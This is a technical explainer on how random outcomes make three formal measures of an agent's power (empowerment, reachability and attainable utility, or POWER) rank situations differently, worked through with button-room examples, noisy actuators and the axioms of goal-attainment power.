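# How random outcomes make empowerment, reachability and attainable utility disagree

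## What each measure reads from the same table of probabilities

Empowerment, reachability and attainable utility are three formal measures of how much power an agent has in a given situation. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program playing a game, and its power is roughly the range of things it could bring about if it chose to. Empowerment comes from research on artificial life. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a drive that would serve any organism, whatever its body or surroundings, in place of a separate goal for each task. Researchers have used reachability when they want a machine to remain able to return to a safe or familiar state. AI safety researchers developed attainable utility in 2019 while trying to stop machines from damaging things that their designers forgot to mention.

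When actions have predictable results, the three measures mostly rise and fall together, since each grows with the number of outcomes the agent can choose among. When results are random, the measures can rank the same two situations in opposite orders because they are defined differently.

### A room with four buttons

All three measures use the same kind of model, a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the ways the world can be), actions, and transition probabilities. A transition probability, written P(s′|s,a), is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. If every transition probability is 0 or 1, the world is deterministic, and an agent that knows the model can predict exactly what each action will do.

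An agent is in a room with four buttons. Each button leads to one of four final states and never fails. A final state leads only back to itself, so the agent presses once and stays in the state it reaches. The transition probabilities from the room fit in a small table.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Button 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Button 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
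| Button 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table contains no goals or values, and empowerment and reachability don't need any. In addition to the table, attainable utility needs a reward function, which assigns each state a number according to how good it is for some goal.

### Empowerment: telling actions apart by their results

Empowerment rests on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If S is the final state and p(s) the probability of each possibility, the entropy is

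H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

measured in bits. It is 0 when the final state is certain and 2 when four states are equally likely, which matches the two yes-or-no questions one would need to identify the state. The conditional entropy H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once one knows which action A the agent took. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, build the measure from the difference between the two:

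I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A).

This is the mutual information between action and outcome. It is symmetric, so knowing the button gives as many bits about the final state as knowing the final state gives about the button. Someone who sees only where the agent ended up could learn that many bits, on average, about which button it pressed.

The amount depends on the agent's habits. An agent that always presses button 1 produces no mutual information, because the final state was never in doubt. If it presses button 1 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, the figure is about 1.79 bits. Equal use of all four buttons gives 2 bits, and no other habit does better. To remove this dependence on behaviour, Klyubin and colleagues treat the table as a communication channel, with actions as the signals sent and later states as the signals received. The capacity of a channel is the largest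 mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can produce:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;S).

The four-button room therefore has an empowerment of 2 bits, even for an agent that never touches the wall. Over n steps, the input is a sequence of n actions and the output is the state after the last one. In the original definition, the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance, though later versions let it respond to what happens along the way.

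*Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, gives two reasons not to simply count the buttons: several actions can lead to the same result, and a single action can lead to different results. Capacity accounts for both. A hundred buttons that all lead to state 1 give 0 bits, and adding a fifth button that duplicates button 1 leaves the room at 2 bits.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) nevertheless objects that empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". The duplicate button shows that the objection cannot be about names or copies. It has more force against the n-step version, because an agent that covers two cells with one action gets further in n actions than an agent that needs two actions for the same move.

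In a deterministic world, the action determines the outcome, so H(S|A) is zero and only H(S) remains to be maximised. H(S) is highest when all the available outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can make them so by choosing suitable probabilities for its actions. Salge and colleagues conclude that deterministic empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can stay put or step to any of four neighbouring cells on an infinite grid. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 5 after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. Its five-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, wherever it stands.

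The word "distinguishable" matters in that conclusion because Klyubin and colleagues measure outcomes at the agent's sensor. When they put a box on the grid that the agent could push and see, five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could choose the box's final position as well as its own. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. The agent in the four-button room sees the complete state, so it can distinguish any two states.

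With noise, H(S|A) is no longer zero, so counting reachable states no longer gives the capacity. One then computes it iteratively, usually with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm typically starts with equal probability for every action and repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose outcome distributions differ most from the average distribution.

### Reachability: getting to a state

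Reachability concerns one target state at a time, and writers use the word for more than one quantity. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give a formula that covers two of them. Let N be the number of steps a policy π takes to get from state x to state y, with N infinite if it never arrives. Then

R(x;y) = max over π of E[γ^N],

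where E denotes the expected value and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ below 1 this is discounted reachability, which penalises delay. At γ = 0.9, a state that the agent can reach for certain scores 0.9 if it is one step away and 0.81 if it is two steps away. In the four-button room each final state scores 0.9.

Setting γ to 1 removes the penalty, and the formula becomes

R(x;y) = max over π of P(N < ∞),

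the highest probability with which any policy ever arrives. To see why, hold the policy fixed and let γ approach 1. Runs that never arrive contribute nothing to the expected value at any γ below 1. Runs that do arrive contribute γ^N, which approaches 1 however long they took. What remains is the probability of arriving. Krakovna and colleagues also prove that the result is the same whether one picks the best policy before or after taking the limit.

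This maximum reaching probability can take any value from 0 to 1, but Krakovna and colleagues describe the undiscounted version as computing "whether y is reachable in any number of steps", which sounds like a yes-or-no test. That description is exact for their worked example, in which an agent can break two vases. The example is deterministic, so the agent can reach each state either with certainty or not at all, and every state is assigned 1 or 0. With random transitions, a state that the best policy reaches one time in a hundred is still reachable, but its maximum reaching probability is 0.01.

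That yes-or-no answer is possible reachability, which counts a state if some policy reaches it with probability above zero. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses sets of this kind, made up of every state the agent can reach with positive probability after a given action. Reachability is often described as counting any state with a nonzero chance, however small, but that description doesn't fit the formula from Krakovna and colleagues, which uses each state's maximum reaching probability. The two measures agree in the four-button room because each of the 4 possible final states has a maximum reaching probability of 1, so the count and the sum of the probabilities are both 4.

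### Attainable utility: doing well by a goal

Attainable utility starts from a goal, in the form of a reward function R. For each state s it is the optimal value

V*(s) = max over π of E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …],

where s₀ is s itself and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. In words, it is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it pursues that goal as well as possible.

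Reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility. If a reward function gives 1 on arrival in state 3 and nothing otherwise, the attainable utility from the room is γ, which equals the discounted reachability of state 3. If the agent instead receives 1 on every step it spends in state 3, the total is γ/(1−γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9. Krakovna and colleagues therefore require, for the equivalence to hold, that the agent cannot reach the rewarded state again in the same episode. In the *Conservative Agency* experiments, Turner and colleagues got the same effect by capping the values at 1.

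A single goal is a poor gauge of power, since an agent may happen to be well placed for that goal and no other. POWER, in capitals, is an average over goals. One draws a reward function at random from some distribution, computes the optimal value, and takes the expectation:

POWER(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a critique of the conclusions others draw from POWER, explains the two adjustments. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it has no control over. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1 and future rewards are discounted less.

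For the four-button room, let each state's reward be an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The best policy is to press the button for the final state with the highest reward, M, and collect M on every later step. Those rewards are worth M·γ/(1−γ), and multiplying by the factor (1−γ)/γ in POWER's definition gives M. POWER is therefore the expected highest of four uniform draws. The chance that all n draws fall below x is xⁿ, so the expected maximum is n/(n+1). With four buttons, the room's POWER is 0.8 at every discount factor.

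### Adding buttons

The same arithmetic works for a room with any number n of reliable buttons that lead to n different final states.

| Buttons | Empowerment (bits) | Possible final states | Sum of maximum reaching probabilities | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 0.889 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0.941 |

Every column rises with n, so all the measures rank these rooms in the same order. Goal-attainment power also gives this order. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines it so that an agent who can attain any of k goals for sure scores log₂ k, which is the same 2 bits for four buttons.

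The columns differ in where they start and how fast they grow. An agent with one button has no choice, so its empowerment is 0. Its POWER is 0.5, because a random goal gives an average reward of 0.5 to an agent that cannot choose its outcome. Going from 8 buttons to 16 doubles the number of final states and adds one bit of empowerment, but it adds only about 0.05 to POWER because the best of eight random rewards is already high.

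The measures rank individual rooms the same way, but their different shapes can make them disagree about averages. Suppose a coin toss places the agent in a room with 1 button or a room with 16, and we compare its average score with the score of a room with 4. Average empowerment is 2 bits, the same as in the 4-button room. The average number of final states is 8.5, which is higher than in the 4-button room. Average POWER is about 0.72, which is lower than in the 4-button room.

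### Disagreements that owe nothing to chance

Randomness does not explain every gap between the measures. Turner, Smith and their co-authors compared POWER with empowerment in an appendix to their work on power-seeking, and the two measures disagreed even though the worlds were fully deterministic.

Part of the disagreement comes from the horizon. The n-step form of empowerment depends only on where the agent is after exactly n actions, and someone has to choose n. In one of the appendix's examples, the value depends on whether n is even, so it has no limit as n grows. The same happens when an agent starts at a hub with three side rooms and can walk from the hub into any room, but from a room only back to the hub. After an odd number of steps it can be in any of the three rooms, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. After an even number it is back at the hub whatever it did, so empowerment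 is 0. Reachability doesn't alternate this way, because it depends on whether the agent ever arrives, not on where it is at a set step. POWER doesn't alternate either. With uniform rewards, it approaches 0.625 as γ approaches 1, halfway between the expected best reward of the three side rooms (0.75) and the expected reward of the hub (0.5).

However, POWER has its own adjustable parameter, the discount factor γ. Turner and colleagues compare a state that offers two final outcomes immediately with a state that offers three after one step of waiting. For uniform rewards, the first state has a POWER of 2/3, and the second has (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which is larger only when γ exceeds 2/3. One-step empowerment is higher for the first state, 1 bit to 0, and two-step empowerment is higher for the second, 1.58 bits to 1. The transition probabilities don't determine whether three options later are better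 than two now, so each measure's ranking depends on a parameter that must be chosen separately.

Changing n does not help in the appendix's other case, where two states have equal empowerment at every horizon although one allows more control over what happens along the way. Two small buildings show the same pattern. In both, the agent first enters a left or a right hallway and then a left or a right final room, where it stays. In the rigid building, the left hallway leads only to the left room and the right hallway only to the right room. In the open building, each hallway leads to both rooms. In either building, the agent can be in either hallway after one step and in either room after two or more, so empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. Every reading of reachability also gives the two buildings the same value, since the same four places lie at the same distances.

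If the agent's goal rewards the left hallway and the right room, it can collect both rewards in the open building but only one in the rigid building. POWER reflects this difference. With γ = 0.5 and uniform rewards, it is about 0.617 for the rigid building and 0.667 for the open one. Empowerment does not reflect it because it depends only on the last state, whereas rewards accrue along the way.

Turner and colleagues note that empowerment could be repaired by measuring the capacity of the channel from actions to trajectories (complete sequences of states), under policies that always take the same action in the same state. They still consider POWER the better fit for Markov decision processes, because its definition uses optimal value directly. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the comparison and the conclusion. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge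 Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) adopts a trajectory-based definition in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. In deterministic worlds, empowerment under this definition equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories.

Both versions give the rigid building 1 bit, because it allows two trajectories, and the open building 2 bits, because it allows four. The versions differ in the hub. An agent that must choose the same side room on every visit has three trajectories at any horizon, so its empowerment stays at 1.58 bits. An agent that can choose again on each visit gains another 1.58 bits with every return to the hub, so its empowerment grows without limit as the horizon lengthens.

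The repaired measure still differs from POWER. The open building and the four-button room each allow exactly four trajectories, so both now have 2 bits of empowerment, but POWER is 0.667 in the building and 0.8 in the room. This difference arises even though every transition probability in both worlds is 0 or 1. In the building, two successive choices between two options produce four trajectories, but an agent with a random goal gets only the better of two rewards at each stage. In the room, the agent gets the best of four rewards and keeps it.

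## Unreliable actuators: one action with an uncertain result

Each button in the four-button room now produces its intended final state with probability 1 − ε and each of the other three states with probability ε/3. This kind of actuator error is a slip, in which the agent presses the right button but gets the wrong result. With ε = 0.3, button 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to each of states 2, 3 and 4 with probability 0.1. As before, the agent presses only once.

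### What a slip does to each measure

Suppose the agent presses all four buttons equally often. The four final states are then equally likely, so H(S) is 2 bits, the highest value it can have. The conditional entropy H(S|A) has two parts. Someone who knows which button the agent pressed still doesn't know whether it slipped, and that uncertainty amounts to

h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1−ε) log₂(1−ε)

bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. If the button did slip, three states are equally likely, which adds log₂ 3 bits in a fraction ε of cases. The total is the same for every button, so no other habit of pressing could reduce it. The capacity is therefore

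Empowerment = 2 − h(ε) − ε log₂ 3.

Reachability is easier to calculate. The best way to reach each of the four states is to press its button, which succeeds with probability 1 − ε, so the maximum reaching probabilities sum to 4(1 − ε). The number of possible final states stays at 4, because the chance of a slip doesn't make any state unreachable.

For POWER, let Rᵢ be the reward of state i and let R̄ be the average reward of the four states. The expected reward from pressing button i is (1−ε)Rᵢ plus ε/3 times each of the other three rewards. Collecting terms gives

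λRᵢ + (1−λ)R̄, where λ = 1 − 4ε/3.

As long as λ is positive, the best button is still the one for the state with the highest reward. With uniform rewards, the highest of the four averages 0.8 and R̄ averages 0.5, so

POWER = 0.8λ + 0.5(1−λ) = 0.5 + 0.3λ.

| Slip rate ε | λ | Empowerment (bits) | Possible final states | Sum of maximum reaching probabilities | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 |
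| 0.1 | 0.87 | 1.37 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.68 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |

At ε = 0.75 every button leads to every state with probability 1/4, so the choice of button makes no difference. Empowerment is zero, and POWER falls to 0.5, the same as for an agent with a single button. All 4 states are still possible, so yes-or-no reachability is the same for this useless control panel as for a perfect one.

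Between those ends, empowerment falls much faster than the others. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes it as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states that an agent can bring about. By that measure, four buttons that slip 10% of the time are equivalent to 2.6 reliable ones, and four that slip 30% of the time to about 1.6. Even a 1% slip rate reduces capacity by nearly 5%, whereas POWER loses little more than 1% of its margin over the no-choice value of 0.5. Empowerment falls faster because even rare errors make every result slightly uncertain, so h(ε) rises very steeply near zero.

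Past ε = 0.75, the room becomes useful again to an agent that knows the transition probabilities. If ε = 1, each button never produces its own state, so the agent can rule out the state it likes least by pressing that state's button. This leaves it better off than at ε = 0.75, where each button works a quarter of the time. At ε = 1, POWER is 0.6, the sum of the maximum reaching probabilities is 4/3, and empowerment is log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits.

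### Weak influence

The slipping button is equivalent to a button that works with probability λ and otherwise has no effect. When it has no effect, a random draw picks one of the four states, including the intended one. At ε = 0.3, the press takes effect 60% of the time, and the draw picks the intended state another 10% of the time. So λ measures how much influence the agent has over the result, and the measures differ in how they respond to λ when it is small.

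| λ | Slip rate ε | POWER above 0.5 | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.03 | 0.020 |

Halving the agent's influence halves what that influence adds to POWER but cuts empowerment to about a quarter, because for small λ the capacity is close to 3λ²/(2 ln 2), or 2.16λ² bits.

Expected reward falls in proportion to λ because it is an average weighted by probability. Shifting one percentage point of probability from a random draw to the agent's favourite state adds the same amount of expected reward, however many points have already been shifted.

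Information works differently because it depends on how much the action changes the probability of the result. Pressing button 1 raises the probability of state 1 from 1/4 to (1+3λ)/4 and lowers that of each other state from 1/4 to (1−λ)/4. The information in a result is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For small λ, this is about 3λ if state 1 comes up and −λ if any other state does (in natural units; dividing by ln 2 gives bits). If the results still came up with their old probabilities, 1/4 for state 1 and 3/4 for the others combined, these amounts would average to zero: 3λ/4 − 3λ/4 = 0. The average is above zero only because the probabilities have shifted by an amount proportional to λ. The logarithms are also roughly proportional to λ, so the average information is roughly proportional to λ².

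The same rule applies to testing a slightly loaded die, where detecting a bias half as large takes about four times as many throws. An observer trying to infer the agent's choices from their results faces the same problem. But an agent that wants state 1 benefits from any bias toward it on the first press, even if no one could detect that bias.

### Four slipping buttons or two reliable ones

Because the measures discount unreliability at different rates, they can rank two rooms in opposite orders. For example, one room might have four buttons that slip 30% of the time, and the other two buttons that never do.

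| | Four buttons, 30% slip | Two reliable buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.64 | 1 |
| Possible final states | 4 | 2 |
| Sum of maximum reaching probabilities | 2.8 | 2 |
| POWER | 0.68 | 0.667 |

Empowerment is higher for the two reliable buttons, and everything else in the table is higher for the four unreliable ones. Suppose the reliable buttons lead to states 1 and 2. An agent that wants either of those states does better with the reliable buttons, because it succeeds with probability 1 instead of 0.7. An agent that wants state 3 or state 4 succeeds with probability 0.7 in the four-button room and has no chance in the other. Over the four goals, the four-button room loses 0.3 on each of the first two and gains 0.7 on each of the last two, a net gain of 0.8.

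The slip rate at which the reliable pair overtakes the four buttons is different for each measure.

| Measure | Reliable pair scores higher once the slip rate exceeds |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | 19% |
| Goal-attainment power with ζ = 2 | 29% |
| POWER with uniform rewards | 33% |
| Sum of maximum reaching probabilities | 50% |
| Possible final states | never |

Goal-attainment power rates the four unreliable buttons and the reliable pair almost equally because Heitzig and Potham built a preference for reliability into it. One of their axioms requires that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes counts as more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses. This forces the exponent ζ above 1, and they argue that 2 is a natural choice. With ζ = 2 and a 30% slip rate, the four buttons score log₂(4 × 0.7²), or 0.97 bits, just under the reliable pair's 1 bit. With ζ = 1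 they would score 1.49. A measure built entirely from goals can therefore agree with empowerment if it penalises uncertainty enough, so the reversal does not cleanly separate information-based measures from goal-based ones.

POWER's ranking also depends on the distribution of rewards. With uniform rewards, the four buttons beat the pair by only 0.68 to 0.667. If each state is instead worth 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, POWER is 0.25 for the four buttons and 0.19 for the pair, a much larger advantage. If the probability is 0.9, the pair wins by 0.99 to 0.96. When almost every state is good, an agent needs only one or two alternatives to avoid the occasional bad one, and it matters most that those alternatives work reliably. Empowerment doesn't use rewards, so it is 0.64 bits for the four buttons and 1 bit for the pair in both cases.

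Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that capacity describes what someone can communicate over many uses of a channel. Given a thousand separate copies of the slipping room, an agent could arrange its presses redundantly enough for an observer to recover almost 643 bits from the final states with very little risk of error. A thousand copies of the reliable room would carry 1,000 bits. But the agent has only one press, and no single press in the slipping room can carry any message with certainty, because every button can lead to every state. The figure of 0.64 bits correctly compares the rooms as communication channels, but an agent with one press is trying to reach a goal rather than communicate.

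Reversals of this kind also occur among randomly generated situations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 one-step situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes, and drew each action's outcome probabilities at random from all possible distributions. They grouped the situations into 1,000 environments of 50 and ranked each group by capacity and by a score that rises with goal-attainment power. At the settings they used (ζ = 1 and no discounting), that score puts situations in the same order as the sum of maximum reaching probabilities. The rank correlation between the two orderings, Kendall's τ, averaged 0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that about one pair of situations in five was ranked in opposite orders.

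They also compared both scores with an intermediate quantity, the information that the outcome carries about the agent's goal. In 58% of environments, the situation with the highest capacity also had the most such information. Both scores agreed more closely with this quantity when each action put most of its probability on a few outcomes, which makes the world closer to deterministic. τ rose from 0.75 to 0.81 for capacity and from 0.62 to 0.72 for the attainment score. The simulation probably understates the disagreement in less artificial settings, because every outcome was a candidate goal and the agent had no useless things to control.

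### Failures that show and failures that don't

So far, every failed press has led to the state that some other button is meant to produce. Suppose instead that each button jams a quarter of the time, leaving the agent in a fifth final state that no button is meant to produce. The chance of reaching the intended state is 75%, the same as for buttons that slip at ε = 0.25.

The slipping buttons have a capacity of 2 − h(0.25) − 0.25 log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits, about half that of the jamming buttons. A jamming button produces its intended state three times in four, and that state identifies the button the agent pressed, which gives 2 bits. A jam gives no information because it is equally likely after any button. The empowerment of the jamming buttons is therefore 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

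Jams and slips differ in which results leave the observer uncertain about the button. A jam leaves all 2 bits of uncertainty, but only a quarter of presses jam, so the average is 0.5 bits. The observer can't tell when a slip has happened, so every result is in doubt, including the three quarters that are genuine, and 1.21 bits of uncertainty remain whichever state comes up.

The probability of success does not reflect any of this, because it measures only how likely the agent is to get the state it wanted and treats both kinds of failure the same.

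Jams can raise empowerment further. According to Jung and colleagues, empowerment is at its maximum when no two actions can lead to the same outcome. If each of the four buttons has its own jam state, the final state always shows which button was pressed. Empowerment is then the full 2 bits even though the buttons still fail a quarter of the time, and it would stay there if they failed every time.

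| What happens on the 25% of failed presses | Chance of the intended state | Empowerment (bits) | POWER, jam states have random rewards | POWER, jam states are worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip to another button's state | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| One jam state for all buttons | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.725 | 0.600 |
| A separate jam state for each button | 0.75 | 2 | 0.738 | 0.600 |

POWER does vary with the kind of failure, but for a different reason. It depends on the reward the agent gets when an action fails. An agent that aims for its favourite state and slips lands in one of the three it liked less, whose rewards average 0.4. A jam state with its own random reward averages slightly more, at 0.5. If each button has its own jam state, the agent can also take those rewards into account when it chooses a button. But if a jam is worth nothing, as when a machine stops, slipping is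 better than jamming. Empowerment is the same whatever a jam is worth, so the two measures can again rank rooms in opposite orders, this time rooms with equal success rates.

Whether reachability differs between the three rooms depends on which states are counted. The sum over the four intended states is 3 in every room. Counting the jam states as reachable adds 0.25 for the shared jam and 1 for the separate jams. The number of possible final states also rises, from 4 without jam states to 5 with the shared jam and 8 with separate jams. An analyst who doesn't consider a jammed button an achievement would leave the jam states out, but nothing in the transition probabilities identifies them as failures.

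Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a two-goal example of the same gap. An interface achieves the person's goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. The result carries 0.9 bits about the goal, but the success rate alone guarantees only 0.531 bits, which is 1 − h(0.1), the capacity of two buttons that slip 10% of the time. At a given success rate, the result is least informative when slips are spread evenly over the other outcomes. The four slipping buttons are this worst case for four goals.

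Whether an agent can recognise a failure also depends on its sensors, just as the pushable box added to empowerment only when the agent could see it. Suppose the agent in the room with one shared jam state sees only a panel with four lights, and that after a jam the panel lights one of the four at random. Its empowerment drops from 1.5 bits to about 1.01. The buttons still work as often as before, and an agent that wants to be in state 1 is as likely to get there, though it can no longer be sure that it has.

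### Movement with a random error

A button has a fixed list of possible results, but a limb, a vehicle or a thrown ball can end up anywhere along a continuous range, usually near where the agent aimed. The standard model adds a random Gaussian error to the intended position. Suppose an agent slides a block along a line towards position A, and the block stops at S = A + Z, where the error Z has mean zero and variance N.

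For continuous quantities, entropy is defined with an integral in place of the sum, and a Gaussian with variance v has entropy ½ log₂(2πe·v). Once one knows A, the only uncertainty left in S is the error, so the conditional entropy is ½ log₂(2πe·N). If the average squared distance of the agent's aims from the centre is at most P, the variance of S is at most P + N. No distribution with that variance has higher entropy than a Gaussian. Subtracting one entropy from the other gives

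Empowerment = ½ log₂(1 + P/N).

Engineers call P the signal power and N the noise power. The formula gives a finite number only if P is limited and N is above zero. If there is no error, the agent can encode unlimited information in the decimal places of a single position. Salge and colleagues note that capacity is infinite in that case, and would also be infinite if the agent could space its aims as far apart as it liked, since any error is negligible beside a large enough gap.

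If the error has a standard deviation of 1 cm, so that N = 1 cm², and the signal power is 15 cm², then empowerment is ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits. This is the same as for four reliable buttons, even though the agent can aim at infinitely many positions.

Possible reachability is not useful here because it doesn't depend on how accurate the agent is. The block has zero probability of stopping at any exact point, so strictly speaking, no point is reachable. But the probability that it stops within a millimetre of any given point is above zero, however far away the point is, so with even the smallest tolerance, every point is reachable. A useful version has to specify a tolerance and measure the probability of stopping within it. That probability is also the attainable utility of a goal whose utility is 1 inside the tolerance and 0 outside. The figures below are for a target that the agent can aim at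 directly.

| Standard deviation of error | Empowerment (bits) | Chance of stopping within 1 cm | Chance of stopping within 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 2.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 2 cm | 1.12 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| 4 cm | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 8 cm | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Increasing the error from 1 cm to 2 cm reduces the agent's empowerment by 0.88 bits. Its chance of success barely changes if it needs to be within 5 cm, but falls by nearly half if it needs to be within 1 cm. The drop in empowerment is the same in both cases because capacity is calculated without a tolerance. The bottom rows show the same pattern as the weak buttons. Each doubling of a large error halves the chance of hitting a small target, while empowerment falls by a factor approaching four.

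The power limit is more a mathematical convenience than a description of real machines. It restricts the average square of the agent's aims, so the agent may occasionally aim very far away. Salge and colleagues say that a hard range would suit a robot better, such as an arm that can accelerate only between −4 and +10 m/s², but they knew of no direct way to compute the capacity under such a limit when there are several inputs and outputs with correlated noise. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) note in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* that the capacity of a continuous channel is known only in a few special cases, such as the power-limited channel described here.

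When the agent can push a system in several independent directions, each direction is a Gaussian channel of its own. With noise power 1, a direction contributes ½ log₂(1 + g·p), where p is the power that the agent spends on it and the gain g is the factor by which the system amplifies that power. The capacity is the largest total that the agent can get by dividing P among the directions. (Salge and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues print the amplification of the push itself in place of g. The standard formula uses its square.)

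Because power is divided this way, the noise level can reorder states even when empowerment is the only measure in use. Suppose one state offers a single direction with a gain of 16, and another offers two directions with a gain of 4 each. At P = 1, the first state has 2.04 bits of empowerment and the second has 1.58. At P = 10, the first has 3.67 and the second has 4.39, with the order changing at P = 3. The formula depends only on the ratio of power to noise, so making the noise ten times stronger has the same effect as making the agent ten times weaker. Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in a simulated pendulum with a motor at its pivot. With a weak motor, empowerment was highest near the upright position. With a strong motor, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around the straight-down position, and a controller that sought empowerment could leave the pendulum hanging there.

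A longer control signal may not help either. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) analyzes a linear system in which the effects of old inputs fade as the system settles. The capacity levels off as the signal gets longer, because noise has masked the effects of the earlier inputs by the time the result is observed.

In living bodies, the error grows with the strength of the muscle command. Trendafilov and Polani (2019), in *Information-theoretic Sensorimotor Foundations of Fitts’ Law*, simulated an arm with this property and compared four ways of speeding up and slowing down. All four movements took 200 milliseconds and ended at the same 16 cm mark. Their average empowerment along the way ranged from 0.82 bits for a sine-wave acceleration to 0.94 bits for a profile that pushed harder at the start and so avoided the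 highest speeds. A measure based only on the target would score all four equally. Trendafilov and Polani suggest that people may choose movements that keep empowerment high, but they used hypothetical noise levels and did not test the idea on people.

### Computing empowerment for pendulums and bicycles

Most physical systems are not simple Gaussian channels, because the same push has different effects at different speeds and angles. Jung and colleagues handle this by keeping the states continuous and giving the agent only a few possible actions. They list every action sequence of a given length, such as three, and model the possible end states of each sequence as a Gaussian with its own centre and spread.

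They then run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on these clouds. Comparing each cloud with the current mixture of all the clouds requires an integral over the whole state space, which they estimate by sampling. They draw 200 end states from each cloud, compute the ratio of each state's likelihood under its own action sequence to its likelihood under the mixture, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Computation grows with the square of the number of sequences, so the method can handle five actions over three steps (125 sequences) but not long horizons. When the agent doesn't know the dynamics, it estimates them from its own experience with Gaussian process regression, which gives a spread along with each prediction.

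An agent with no other goal then looks one step ahead and picks the action that leads to the state with the highest empowerment. In simulation, this was enough to swing a pendulum upright and keep it balanced, even though the motor was too weak to lift it directly. The pendulum followed nearly the same path as the one the researchers computed for an agent whose explicit goal was to get upright as fast as possible. The same rule kept a bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions. It also brought a two-link gymnast into a handstand, although the researchers had supplied a special balancing action for that position. In these tasks, failure leaves few options. A fallen bicycle stays down whatever the rider does, so its empowerment is zero.

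The agreement between empowerment and the obvious goal in these tasks depends on how much noise is added to the simulation. The simulated pendulum, bicycle and gymnast are deterministic. Without noise, different action sequences would almost always end in at least slightly different states, and every state would receive the same maximum score, the logarithm of the number of sequences. Jung and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the transitions, which they interpret as a limit on how finely the agent can act or sense. Too little noise left almost every state near the maximum score, while too much made the outcomes overlap until the agent could no longer tell its actions apart. They had no general rule for the right amount and found it for each task by trial and error.

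## What can be proved about the gap between distinguishing outcomes and attaining goals

The rooms with slipping and jamming buttons show that empowerment can disagree with measures based on goals, but not how large the disagreement can get. Several recent theorems put limits on its size. Most concern goal-attainment power, which is easy to compare with empowerment because both are measured in bits and both equal log₂ k for an agent that can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty.

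### The axioms behind goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham start from the probability C_g that a person who pursued goal g would attain it, with a discount if this takes several steps. A goal is a set of states that the person would like the world to be in. The measure combines these probabilities over all the goals that the person might have:

Goal-attainment power = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ.

The formula follows from four requirements on the score. Renaming the goals should not change it, and it should rise with each C_g. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations should not affect which of them scores higher, and adding an unattainable goal should not change the score. Together these requirements imply that the score depends on a sum Σ f(C_g), where f is increasing and f(0) = 0.

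If every goal takes one step longer, every C_g shrinks by the same factor, and this should not change the order of any two situations. Only positive powers, negative powers and logarithms meet this requirement, and of these only positive powers are finite at zero, so f(C) must be proportional to C^ζ with ζ > 0. The logarithm in front is needed because, if a person wants one thing from each of two unconnected games, their power in the pair should be the sum of their power in each. The probabilities multiply, so the sums over goals multiply too, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

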